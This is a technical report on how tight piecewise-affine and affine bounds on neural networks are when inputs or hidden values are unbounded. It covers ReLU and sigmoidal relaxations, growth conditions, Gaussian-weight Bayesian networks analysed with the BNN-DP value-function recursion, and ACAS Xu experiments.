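# How tight piecewise-affine bounds on neural networks are when inputs are unbounded

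## What is being bounded, and where do unbounded inputs come from?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Such a proof covers the whole set, which usually has infinitely many members, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Because a network is a complicated function, most verification software encloses it between two much simpler functions, a lower bound and an upper bound, and analyzes those instead. The proof is more useful when these bounds follow the network closely. This report examines the difficulty that arises when the inputs to these functions have no upper or lower limit.

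### Networks and the usual verification question

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write layer i as z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i). Here z_{i−1} is the vector of values from the previous layer, W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a vector of constants called biases, and σ_i is the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that usually acts on each number separately. A neuron's value before σ_i acts on it is its pre-activation, and its value afterwards is its activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which would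 be easy to verify.

The usual question is whether the output f(x) lies in a set Y whenever the input x lies in a set X. For an image classifier, X might be the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. This X is a box, or hyperrectangle, because each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit.

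A verification method is sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold, though it may return "unknown". Methods that always reach the correct verdict exist for some networks, but they require a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that the problem is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, so no known algorithm stays fast on every such network as the networks grow. Researchers are therefore interested in enclosures that are less precise but take less computation.

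### Interval, affine and piecewise-affine relaxations

Such an enclosure is called a relaxation. A relaxation of a function f over a set T is a pair of simpler functions, one never above f on T and the other never below it. In an interval relaxation, both functions are constants. In an affine relaxation, both have the form a·x + b, so their graphs are straight lines when x is a single number and flat planes when x is a vector. A piecewise-affine relaxation divides T into cells and uses a separate affine pair on each. A relaxation is sound if its inequalities hold at every point of T, and it is tighter the closer its two functions are to f. There are several ways to measure this closeness, and the simplest is the area between the two bounds.

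On the interval [−1, 2], the graph of ReLU is flat at 0 from x = −1 to x = 0 and then rises with slope 1 to the point (2, 2). The best interval relaxation bounds it by the constants 0 and 2, which enclose an area of 6. For an affine relaxation, the natural upper bound is the line through the graph's endpoints, (−1, 0) and (2, 2), which is (2/3)x + 2/3. This line is exact at both endpoints and 2/3 too high at the kink. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. The area between the upper and lower lines is 1.5 when α = 1 and 3 when α = 0. Splitting the interval at 0 gives a piecewise-affine relaxation with two cells and no error, because ReLU equals 0 on the left cell and x on the right cell.

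The upper line depends on the ends of the interval, and it is worth seeing exactly where. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, fix a slope m and then compute the smallest offset that keeps the line above f:

b(m) = max of f(x) − m·x over all x in [l, u].

With m = 2/3 on [−1, 2], the expression f(x) − m·x equals 2/3 at both ends and 0 at the kink, so the offset is 2/3, as above. On [−1, 4], the same slope would need an offset of 4/3. The line with offset 2/3 would be unsound there because at x = 4 it reaches only 3.33, while ReLU gives 4. An affine relaxation is guaranteed to hold only on the interval it was computed for, so a verifier has to know l and u before it can draw the line.

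### Limits for every neuron

Verifiers get these limits by working forward from the input. The technique that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic. To find the largest possible pre-activation, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds the results. Shmuel and Katz use a small example network with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each between −1 and 1. The pre-activations in its first layer are x₀ + 1, 2x₀ − 3x₁ and x₁, with ranges [0, 2], [−5, 5] and [−1, 1]. The layer's activation function is the absolute value, so the activations have ranges [0, 2], [0, 5] and [0, 1]. One neuron in the next layer adds the first two activations and subtracts the third, so interval arithmetic puts its pre-activation in [−1, 7].

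Direct calculation shows that that neuron's true range is [−2/3, 6]. The computed limits, [−1, 7], are sound but a little loose, because interval arithmetic treats the three activations as if they could vary independently. Reaching 7 would require x₁ to be both −1 and 0. A verifier that uses only the computed limits cannot confirm that the pre-activation never exceeds 6.5, even though this is true. More refined methods remove some of this slack by carrying affine bounds from layer to layer and converting them to numbers only at the end.

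The standard setting is still a box with finite sides. Kern and colleagues state their problem for inputs in a hyperrectangle, and the two lines they put around each activation function hold only for pre-activations between a finite l and a finite u. Even work on properties meant to cover the whole input space uses a bounded box. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) concerns global robustness, roughly the requirement that any two nearby inputs produce nearby outputs wherever they lie, but it defines "global" as a rectangular region with a lower and an upper limit in every dimension. Piecewise-affine bounds are used in this setting too. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) lay a finite grid over a box and refine the bounds by subdividing it. The pieces serve to make the bounds more precise, and each piece is itself a bounded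 region.

### Gaussian weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. This distribution expresses how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. In principle, training applies Bayes' rule to a prior distribution to obtain the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for ordinary networks, so practitioners commonly approximate it with a Gaussian distribution, a procedure called Gaussian variational inference. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023), the central work on this subject, mainly studies networks trained this way.

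Such a network makes a prediction by averaging. In regression, where the output is a quantity, the prediction at x is E[f^w(x)], the mean output over all random draws of the weights w. In classification one first passes the outputs through softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers adding up to one, then averages those numbers over the weights and picks the label with the largest average. BNN-DP covers both cases by writing h for either the identity function or softmax, and it seeks bounds on

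the minimum and the maximum, over all x in T, of E[h(f^w(x))].

Here T is a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, typically a small box around a test point. The formula combines the worst case over inputs x in T with the average over the distribution of the weights.

The assumption of the previous pages fails here, even though the input is still bounded. The support of a random quantity is the set of values it can take (strictly, the smallest closed set that contains it with probability one), and the support of a Gaussian is the entire real line. Suppose a single neuron has one input x between 0.9 and 1.1. If its weight were fixed at 0.5 and its bias at 0, the pre-activation would lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose instead that the weight is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the bias is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. At x =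 1 the pre-activation is then Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. It exceeds 1 about once in 5,000 draws and exceeds 2 with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The probability is positive for every finite threshold, so no finite u can be an upper limit on the neuron's value, even if T is shrunk to the single point x = 1.

In general, given the values z of one layer, each pre-activation in the next is Gaussian with mean μ·(z, 1) and variance (z, 1) Σ (z, 1)ᵀ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that neuron's weights and bias, and the extra 1 carries the bias. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero but doesn't cap positive ones, so the next layer receives a vector z whose entries can be arbitrarily large. The mean is affine in z and the variance is quadratic in z, so both can be arbitrarily large as well.

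In the example, the expected activation after ReLU at x = 1 is 0.50001, so the far tail hardly affects the prediction. The prediction also needs to be bounded only for inputs in T. But BNN-DP works through the network layer by layer, and at each hidden layer it needs bounds on the expected final output given that layer's values, z. Adams and colleagues call this expected output a value function. Because z is unbounded, a bound that held only for z in some box would not cover the draws in which z falls outside it, and those draws count toward the average.

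Adams and colleagues use piecewise-affine bounds because the support is generally unbounded, and they argue that a single affine bound on a nonlinear function over an unbounded set would be overly conservative. They also point out that if the support is unbounded, at least one cell of the partition must be unbounded too. Further partitioning therefore can't make every cell arbitrarily small, as it can in a finite box.

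The infinite ranges come from the Gaussian, not from the Bayesian treatment as such. Some ways of approximating a posterior, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a sampling method) and dropout (which switches off neurons at random), in practice average predictions over a finite collection of ordinary networks. Each network has fixed weights, so its hidden values are bounded over a compact T, and so are those of the whole collection. Adams and colleagues mention that their scheme also applies to this case.

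### Gaussian noise on the input, and open-ended input sets

Unbounded values can also enter an ordinary network with fixed weights through its input, and sensor noise is the standard example. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, take the input to be a Gaussian vector with mean μ and covariance Σ and ask how likely the output is to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They write that Gaussian values "are not bounded" and that existing methods for computing output ranges can hardly handle them. Their algorithm first replaces the whole space with a large bounded set that contains, for instance, more than 99.999% of the probability. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) study the same kind of problem in *BaB-prob*. They also assume a bounded input, and use a high-probability region when the input is unbounded.

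In this setting, one noisy input feeds every neuron in the first layer, so the pre-activations there vary together, with covariance WΣWᵀ for weight matrix W and input covariance Σ. In the Bayesian networks that BNN-DP treats, each neuron draws its own weights, so the pre-activations in a layer are independent given the previous layer's values. The quantity being bounded also differs, since it is a probability here and the average output in BNN-DP.

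Finally, an input set may be unbounded even when nothing is random. Liu and colleagues describe input sets by systems of linear inequalities Cx ≤ d, which need not bound the set in every direction. For example, a requirement on a collision-avoidance system might cover all aircraft beyond a certain distance, with no upper limit. Most of the methods in their survey accept only hyperrectangles as input sets, so the case seldom comes up. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) is an exception. It considers sets with one or more unbounded variables and finds that exact analysis of piecewise-linear activation functions works essentially unchanged, while analysis by relaxation, which takes less computation, needs new relaxations. The accompanying software does not support unbounded sets and none of the benchmarks contains one, so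 these relaxations remain a theoretical result.

When a proof covers an unbounded input set defined by inequalities, looseness in the bound matters equally at every point, however far out. Under a Gaussian distribution, looseness is weighted by the probability of an input that far out, which falls faster than any affine function grows. An affine bound on an unbounded cell can therefore add only a small error to an average, provided that a sound affine bound exists there.

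## Can a single affine function bound a nonlinear one over an unbounded set?

Sometimes it can, depending on how fast the function grows in each direction where the set is unbounded and whether the bound must lie above or below the function. ReLU is the simplest case.

### The triangle relaxation and its limits

On a finite interval [l, u] with l below zero and u above it, three inequalities enclose the graph of y = ReLU(x):

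y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

These lines enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) notes that this triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. No method that treats ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone and encloses it in a convex set can be tighter. The triangle uses both lower lines, whereas an affine relaxation keeps only one.

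The largest gap between the upper line and ReLU is at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). This is always between m/2 and m, where m is the smaller of |l| and u. On [−R, R] the gap is R/2, so it grows without limit as R increases.

As u goes to infinity with l fixed, the upper line tends to x − l, the lowest affine upper bound on [l, ∞). Any such bound must have slope at least 1, or it would eventually fall below ReLU, and must be at least 0 at x = l, so it is at least x − l on the whole interval. As l goes to minus infinity with u fixed, the upper line tends to the constant u. This is the lowest affine upper bound on (−∞, u], because a line with positive slope would become negative far enough to the left, and the line must be at least u at x = u. No affine upper bound exists on the whole real line, since its slope would have to be both at least 1 and at most 0. The lower bounds 0 and x hold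 everywhere.

The upper line x − l exceeds ReLU by −l at every x ≥ 0, including the values that occur most often. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ReLU(x) has mean 0.40. With l = −4, the upper line is x + 4, which has mean 4, about ten times as high. This line is still not sound for the roughly 3 draws in 100,000 that fall below −4. Lowering l to cover more of them loosens the bound by the same amount.

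### When an affine bound exists

The failure on the whole line extends from ReLU to other convex functions. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. If an affine function bounds a convex function from above along a whole line, the convex function is itself affine on that line.

To prove it, suppose that g is convex and that g(x) ≤ ax + b for every real x. Let d(x) = g(x) − ax − b. Subtracting an affine function doesn't affect convexity, so d is convex, and it is never positive. If d were not constant, there would be two points p and q with d(p) < d(q). Convexity would then give

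d(q + t(q − p)) ≥ d(q) + t(d(q) − d(p)) for every t ≥ 0.

The right-hand side grows without limit as t grows, which contradicts d never being positive. So d is constant, and g differs from ax + b by a constant. In several dimensions, the same argument applies along every line the set contains.

Convex functions always have affine lower bounds, such as the tangent at any point where the function is differentiable, and concave functions likewise always have affine upper bounds.

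For functions that are neither convex nor concave, the offset formula of Kern and colleagues, which takes the largest value of f(x) − mx, can be used to test whether an affine upper bound exists. On an unbounded set, such a bound exists exactly when f(x) − mx has a finite upper limit for some slope m.

In one dimension this becomes a condition on growth rates. Let p be the limit superior of f(x)/x as x goes to infinity, and q the limit superior of f(x)/|x| as x goes to minus infinity. A line of slope a can stay above f everywhere only if p ≤ a ≤ −q, which requires p + q ≤ 0. ReLU has p = 1 and q = 0, so it has no affine upper bound. The function −|x| has p = q = −1, and any slope between −1 and 1 works. If p + q is strictly negative and f is bounded on bounded intervals, an affine upper bound always exists. If p + q is exactly zero, a bound may not exist. For example, √|x| has p = q = 0,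 so the only candidate slope is 0, but no horizontal line bounds the function because it is unbounded above.

In any number of dimensions, an affine upper bound must grow at least as fast as the function in every direction in which the set is unbounded, and an affine lower bound must grow no faster in those directions. These conditions are also sufficient for such bounds to exist when the function has finitely many affine pieces and the set is defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

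The condition matters for Gaussian weights. When the example neuron from the previous section, whose weight and bias each have standard deviation 0.1, receives a ReLU activation z ≥ 0, its pre-activation has variance 0.01(z² + 1). This grows quadratically, so no affine function bounds it from above for all z ≥ 0. The standard deviation, 0.1√(z² + 1), grows only linearly and is at most 0.1z + 0.1. BNN-DP relaxes the standard deviation rather than the variance, but it does so over compact sets, where both have affine bounds.

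Whether a bound exists also depends on which variables it may use. Consider a neuron with output y = ReLU(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are nonnegative activations from the previous layer with no upper limit. Its pre-activation z₁ − z₂ can be any real number, so no affine function of the pre-activation bounds the output from above. But y ≤ z₁ always holds, and z₁ is an affine function of the two activations. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU neuron in terms of its input activations when these lie in a finite box. If both activations lie between 0 and U, one of the inequalities in their theorem is y ≤ z₁, which doesn't involve U and therefore still holds as U goes to infinity. The triangle's upper line, by contrast, is (z₁ − z₂ + U)/2, which is U/2 too high when both activations are zero.

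### Tanh and sigmoid

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) stays between 0 and 1. Their only affine bounds on the whole line are constants, because a line with nonzero slope eventually falls below the function in one direction and rises above it in the other. The best affine relaxation of tanh on the whole line is therefore the pair of constants −1 and 1. This is an interval relaxation, which retains no information about how the output depends on x.

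On a finite interval [l, u], sloped lines can bound a sigmoidal function from above and below. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rules for choosing them. Where l and u are both positive, the function is concave, so any tangent is a sound upper bound and the chord between the endpoints is a sound lower bound. Where both are negative, the function is convex, so any tangent is a sound lower bound and the chord is a sound upper bound. When the interval contains zero, the verifier has to search for suitable tangent points for both lines.

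These lines flatten as the interval widens. On [−R, R], the minimum height of an upper line for tanh at x = 0 is about 0.05 for R = 1, 0.66 for R = 10 and 0.94 for R = 100, and it tends to 1 as R grows. Since tanh(0) = 0, this height is also the gap between the line and the function, and unlike the gap for ReLU, it never exceeds 1.

A half-line is an intermediate case. On [0, ∞), the sigmoid's tangent at zero, 0.5 + x/4, is still a sound upper bound, and it is tighter than the constant 1 for x below 2. An affine lower bound can't have a positive slope because the sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the best one is the constant 0.5.

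### Relaxations when one or both limits are missing

*Extending Neural Network Verification* (2023) did not implement its relaxations for unbounded sets, but its journal version does. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) reports working software for unbounded input sets, with both an exact and a relaxed analysis. For arbitrary piecewise-linear activation functions, it implements only the exact analysis and leaves the relaxed one to future work.

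The method represents a set of possible neuron values as a star, which is a center point plus a combination of fixed vectors with coefficients that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities need not bound the set. The exact analysis splits the star wherever an activation function changes from one affine piece to another. The relaxed analysis keeps a single star and adds one new coefficient for each neuron's output y, with inequalities that tie y to the pre-activation x.

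The table gives these inequalities for four activation functions. Leaky ReLU equals x for positive x and γx for negative x, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so ReLU is the case γ = 0. Hard tanh equals x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Hard sigmoid here rises linearly from 0 at x = −3 to 1 at x = 3 and is constant outside that range. The unit step is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. In each row, l is to the left of all the points where the function changes pieces, and u is to the right of them.

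| Activation function | No upper limit: [l, ∞) | No lower limit: (−∞, u] | Neither limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | y ≥ x, y ≥ γx, y ≤ x − (1 − γ)l | y ≥ x, y ≥ γx, y ≤ γx + (1 − γ)u | y ≥ x, y ≥ γx |
| Hard tanh | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − 2(1 − x)/(1 − l) | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≥ −1 + 2(x + 1)/(u + 1) | −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ (x − l)/(3 − l) | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≥ (x + 3)/(u + 3) | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 |
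| Unit step | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − x/l | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≥ x/u | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 |

When the input is unbounded in only one direction, every function in the table still has an upper and a lower affine bound, either sloping or constant. When it is unbounded in both directions, leaky ReLU has no affine upper bound and the other three functions have only constant bounds. This follows from the growth condition.

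Antal and colleagues also give a recipe for any function made of finitely many affine pieces. It takes the convex hull of the pieces' endpoints and extends it in the direction of each unbounded piece. They prove that the result is the smallest convex polyhedron containing the graph. For ReLU on the whole line, the only endpoint is (0, 0) and the two directions are (1, 1) and (−1, 0). These generate everything on or above the graph, so the recipe gives no upper bound, which agrees with the direct argument.

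Some of the printed formulas contain slips, which the table above corrects. For hard tanh with no lower limit and u = 3, the printed lower line is 0.5x + 0.5, which lies above the function at x = 0 (0.5 versus 0). The correct line is 0.5x − 0.5. For hard sigmoid with u on the sloping part, the printed upper limit is u itself, but it should be the function's value at u. In the general recipe, the direction for a leftmost piece of slope m should be (−1, −m), not (−1, m).

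Their experiments show how much these relaxations lose in practice. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Antal and colleagues took one safety property, removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed, and tested 13 networks both ways:

| Speed | Exact analysis: property proved | Relaxed analysis: property proved |
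|---|---|---|
| Limited | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| No upper limit | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The exact analysis is complete, so the property is false wherever that analysis finished without a proof. For unlimited speed, a fair comparison therefore counts only the 7 networks for which the property holds, and the relaxed analysis proved it for none of them. It ran out of its 30 minutes on two and finished without a proof on the other five.

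Without the limit, the relaxed analysis also lost its usual speed advantage. On one network, its running time rose from 23 seconds to 473, while that of the exact analysis, which ran on eight threads instead of one, rose from 49 seconds to 102. Antal and colleagues explain that each relaxed neuron adds another unbounded coefficient. In that network, every neuron from the fourth layer onward had a pre-activation range that included both signs, so all of them needed relaxing. The exact analysis cuts the unbounded set in two at each split, and only one part remains unbounded.

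The relaxed analysis did prove one property over an unbounded set of inputs. The property requires a small thermostat network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, to switch the heater on whenever the heater is off and the temperature is 17 °C or lower, with no lower limit on the temperature. Both analyses proved this in about a tenth of a second. The property depends only on whether the final value crosses a threshold, so a loose bound can be enough.

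### Are affine bounds "overly conservative" for Bayesian networks?

Adams and colleagues give no calculation for their claim that affine bounds are "overly conservative" when the support is unbounded, and the cases differ a good deal.

In regression, the expected output given the last hidden layer's values is an affine function of those values, so it needs no relaxation. If the network has only one hidden layer, the remaining step takes inputs only from the compact set T, where affine bounds always exist. In its regression experiments, BNN-DP had to partition the hidden values for networks with two hidden layers.

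For such a network with ReLU activations, the values z after the first hidden layer are nonnegative. The expected activation of a second-layer neuron is convex in z and grows linearly, so it has an affine upper bound on z ≥ 0. How loose this bound is depends on the neuron. For the example neuron above, the lowest upper line is 0.04 + 0.5z, to two decimal places, and it is never more than about 0.04 too high. If the mean of the bias is −5 instead of 0, the lowest upper line becomes 0.5z. At z = 10 this line equals 5, while the true expected activation is 0.40, and for larger z the error approaches 5. The bound is "overly conservative" for the second neuron but not the first, because the second function bends around z = 10, with long stretches on both sides, while the first bends near z = 0, at the edge of the set.

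In classification, the expected softmax output lies between 0 and 1. By the growth condition, an affine lower bound over z ≥ 0 can't increase with any coordinate of z, and an affine upper bound can't decrease with any. So even if a class becomes more probable as some hidden value grows, the lower bound can't increase with that value.

In other cases, no affine upper bound exists. With leaky ReLU and γ above zero, hidden values can be any real number. For fixed weights, the next neuron's activation is a convex function of z, and averaging over the weights preserves convexity. The average isn't affine, so by the proof above it has no affine upper bound over all z. The same is true for ReLU networks if one takes the formal statement in BNN-DP literally, because it requires bounds at every real vector z, including vectors with negative entries, which ReLU never produces.

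## How does a probabilistic network's prediction become a chain of value functions?

The prediction E[h(f^w(x))] is an average over all the network's weights. Adams and colleagues break it into a sequence of averages, each over one layer's weights, working from the output back to the input. The functions of hidden values z whose affine bounds we discussed in the last section are intermediate results of this sequence.

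### The recursion

Consider a network with K hidden layers. Let z_0 be the input x, let z_k be the activations of hidden layer k, and let W_k be the random matrix of weights and biases that multiplies (z_k, 1) to produce the next layer's pre-activations. The last matrix, W_K, produces the output. Theorem 1 of BNN-DP defines K + 1 value functions, beginning with the last:

V_K(z) = E[h(W_K (z, 1))]

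V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(σ_k(W_{k−1} (z, 1)))] for k = K, K − 1, …, 1.

Each expectation is over the one matrix that appears in it. As before, σ_k is the activation function of layer k, and h is the identity in regression and softmax in classification. By the theorem, V_0(x) equals the prediction at x.

Although the weights are random, V_k is a deterministic function. One could estimate V_k(z) by setting the activations of layer k to z, drawing the remaining weights many times and averaging the outputs.

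The proof uses the law of total expectation, which lets us average first with some random quantities fixed and then over those quantities. When K = 2, fixing W_0 and W_1 also fixes z_2, so only W_2 is still random. Because W_2 is independent of the earlier matrices, fixing them doesn't change its distribution, and the average output is V_2(z_2). The prediction is therefore E[V_2(z_2)]. If we fix only W_0, z_1 is also fixed, and averaging V_2(z_2) over W_1 gives V_1(z_1). The prediction is therefore also E[V_1(z_1)]. Averaging V_1(z_1) over W_0 then gives V_0(x).

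The theorem fails without independence between layers. Suppose a network has one positive input x, one hidden ReLU neuron and no biases, and both weights equal the same standard Gaussian draw w. The output is w²x when w is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean is x/2. The recursion would give V_1(z) = E[w]·z = 0, so the prediction would be 0. For posteriors with correlated layers, Adams and colleagues suggest dividing the weight space into parts and averaging over them, but they do not carry this out.

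They describe the recursion as dynamic programming, which solves a problem backward through a series of smaller ones. Each step here only averages, whereas dynamic programming often chooses the best action at each step. The minimum and maximum over x in T are taken at the end. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar backward recursion for a system whose behavior is predicted by a Bayesian neural network. That recursion runs over time steps instead of layers, and its value functions bound the probability of reaching a goal region.

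### Replacing value functions by bounds

The recursion is exact, but V_k soon becomes too complicated to write down. Corollary 1.1 permits a simpler function in its place. If V̂_k(z) ≥ V_k(z) for every z that layer k can produce, then

E[V̂_k(σ_k(W_{k−1} (z, 1)))] ≥ V_{k−1}(z),

because averaging preserves inequalities. The same holds for lower bounds with the inequality reversed. One can therefore bound V_K, average the bound over W_{K−1}, replace the result by another simple bound, and continue until V_0. The maximum of the final upper bound over T is then at least as large as every prediction in T.

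The corollary also shows how errors accumulate. If V̂_k exceeds V_k by some amount at each z, then after the averaging step the excess is the mean of those amounts, weighted by how likely each z is. A bound that is at most 0.04 too high everywhere is therefore still at most 0.04 too high after averaging, whatever the weights. Each further replacement adds its own error, so the error in V̂_0 is a sum of averaged errors, one for each replacement.

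### The average of a ReLU under Gaussian weights

For a given z, each pre-activation in the next layer is Gaussian, with a mean m(z) that is affine in z and a standard deviation r(z). *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) uses this fact to speed up training. For each training example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons requires sampling 1,000 pre-activations instead of a million weights. BNN-DP computes the average by formula instead of sampling.

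For ReLU, write the pre-activation as m + r·t, where t is a standard Gaussian variable. The activation is m + r·t when t > −m/r and zero otherwise. Integrating over t > −m/r gives the mean activation

g(m, r) = m·Φ(m/r) + r·φ(m/r),

where Φ(a) is the probability that t is below a, and φ is the density of t. The integral covers the whole infinite range of the pre-activation, with no truncation and no relaxation. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) credits Frey and Hinton (1999) with introducing this formula to the study of neural networks. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) calls the case r = 1 a "soft ReLU", since it follows ReLU with the kink rounded off. At m = 0, where ReLU is zero, g equals 0.40r.

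The function g is convex in m and r together because, for each fixed t, ReLU(m + r·t) is convex in (m, r), and an average of convex functions is convex. The same argument applied to each fixed draw of the weights shows that g(m(z), r(z)) is convex in z. Adams and colleagues instead prove convexity by computing second derivatives. Their printed formula has the vector (1, 1/r) where it should have (1, −m/r), but the conclusion is correct.

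If V̂_k is affine, say a·z + b, its average over W_{k−1} is

a_1·g(m_1(z), r_1(z)) + … + a_n·g(m_n(z), r_n(z)) + b,

with one term for each of the layer's n neurons. This is exact, and it doesn't require the neurons to be independent of one another, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. BNN-DP does rely on their independence elsewhere, when it computes the probability that a layer's values fall in a given cell.

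### Back to an affine function

The expression above is curved in z, so the next backward step can't use it directly. Proposition 2 of BNN-DP bounds each g(m(z), r(z)) between two affine functions of z on a compact set Z.

The lower bound is the tangent at a point z* in Z, because a convex function never falls below its tangents. Its gradient includes the mean weights multiplied by Φ(m/r), the probability that the neuron is active at z*. This bound would also hold on an unbounded set.

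The upper function does need a compact set, in keeping with the earlier result on convex functions. Over a box, an affine function lies above a convex one everywhere if it does so at every corner, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. BNN-DP avoids them by working with the pair (m, r), which is only two numbers however large the layer is:

1. It finds an affine upper bound ŝ(z) on the variance r(z)² over Z. If the weights are uncorrelated, the variance is a sum of one-variable quadratics, which can be bounded separately. Otherwise, a change of coordinates first brings it into that form.
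2. It converts this into an affine upper bound on r(z). The square root is concave, so its tangent at some value s* lies above it, which gives r(z) ≤ ŝ(z)/(2√s*) + √s*/2.
3. It fits a plane α·m + β·r + c above g on a region that contains every pair (m(z), r(z)) for z in Z.
4. It substitutes m(z) and the bound on r(z) into the plane. The result is affine in z and lies above g as long as β is not negative. For negative β, the substitution needs a lower bound on r(z) instead.

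The appendix of BNN-DP describes the third step as fitting a plane through the three largest points on the edge of the region. If the region is a box and "points on the edge" means its corners, this plane can fail to be an upper bound. For m between −2 and −1 and r between 1 and 2, the values of g at the corners are 0.01, 0.08, 0.17 and 0.40. The plane through the three largest equals −0.15 at the remaining corner, (−2, 1), where g is 0.01. A plane through (−2, 1), (−2, 2) and (−1, 2) is a valid upper bound, because it equals 0.24 at (−1, 1), where g is 0.08. This problem doesn't affect Proposition 2, which assumes only that the plane is a valid upper bound.

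Once every neuron has its two affine bounds, BNN-DP combines them according to the signs of the coefficients in V̂_k. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a neuron's upper bound when the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower bound when the coefficient is negative.

For the example neuron from earlier, with weight mean 0.5, bias mean 0 and both standard deviations 0.1, the procedure gives the upper line 0.25z + 0.25 on z in [−1, 1]. The lower line is the tangent at z = 0, which is 0.25z + 0.04, so the gap between them is 0.21. If the weight were fixed at 0.5 and the bias at 0, the activation would be ReLU(0.5z), and the parallel bounds 0.25z and 0.25z + 0.25 would be 0.25 apart. The gap is slightly smaller with random weights because averaging rounds off the ReLU's kink. On the shorter interval [0.9, 1.1], the mean activation differs from 0.5z by less than 0.00002, so affine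 bounds are almost exact.

A verifier for fixed networks relaxes the ReLU, so it needs limits on the pre-activation. BNN-DP averages the ReLU exactly over all pre-activations and relaxes only the resulting function of z. The averaging step therefore works even though a layer's pre-activations have infinite range. That range matters only if a later value function, which takes the pre-activations as input, has to be bounded over all of it.

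### Why one hidden layer is easy

In regression, the last value function is the affine function V_K(z) = E[W_K]·(z, 1), which depends only on the mean weights of the last layer. If the network has a single hidden layer, the next step back is the last one:

V_0(x) = a_1·g(m_1(x), r_1(x)) + … + a_n·g(m_n(x), r_n(x)) + b,

where the a_i and b are the mean weights and bias of the output. This is an explicit formula for the prediction at each x. The hidden values are still unbounded, but the formula accounts for them exactly. Proposition 2 comes in only because one wants limits that hold for all x in T. As T is compact, one could make those limits as precise as desired by dividing T into small enough pieces.

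In the regression version of the algorithm, Adams and colleagues therefore treat the whole space of the last hidden layer as a single cell. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, the certified range averaged between 0.039 and 0.044 wide, with no clear trend as the layer grew from 64 to 512 neurons.

*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact output mean and variance of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, fixed weights and a Gaussian input. This is the same special case, because here too the hidden pre-activations are Gaussian and the output is an affine function of the activations.

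### The second hidden layer and the softmax

With two hidden layers, V_1 is curved, and its argument z can be any vector of nonnegative numbers. Consider a regression network with one input and two hidden layers of one neuron each, both with the example neuron's weight distribution. Let the output weight have mean 1 and the output bias mean 0. Then

V_2(z) = z

V_1(z) = g(0.5z, 0.1√(z² + 1))

V_0(x) = E[V_1(z_1)],

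where z_1 is the first neuron's activation at input x. The last average has no comparable closed form, because z_1 passes through a second curved function.

For z ≥ 0, the lowest affine upper bound on V_1 is the line 0.5z + 0.04 found earlier, and 0.5z is a lower bound. At x = 1, the mean of z_1 is 0.50001, so the prediction lies between 0.25 and 0.29. Numerical integration gives 0.251. The upper bound is about 0.04 too high because it touches V_1 near z = 0, but z_1 is usually near 0.5. A piecewise-affine bound can follow V_1 more closely where z_1 usually falls and use a separate cell for the unbounded remainder.

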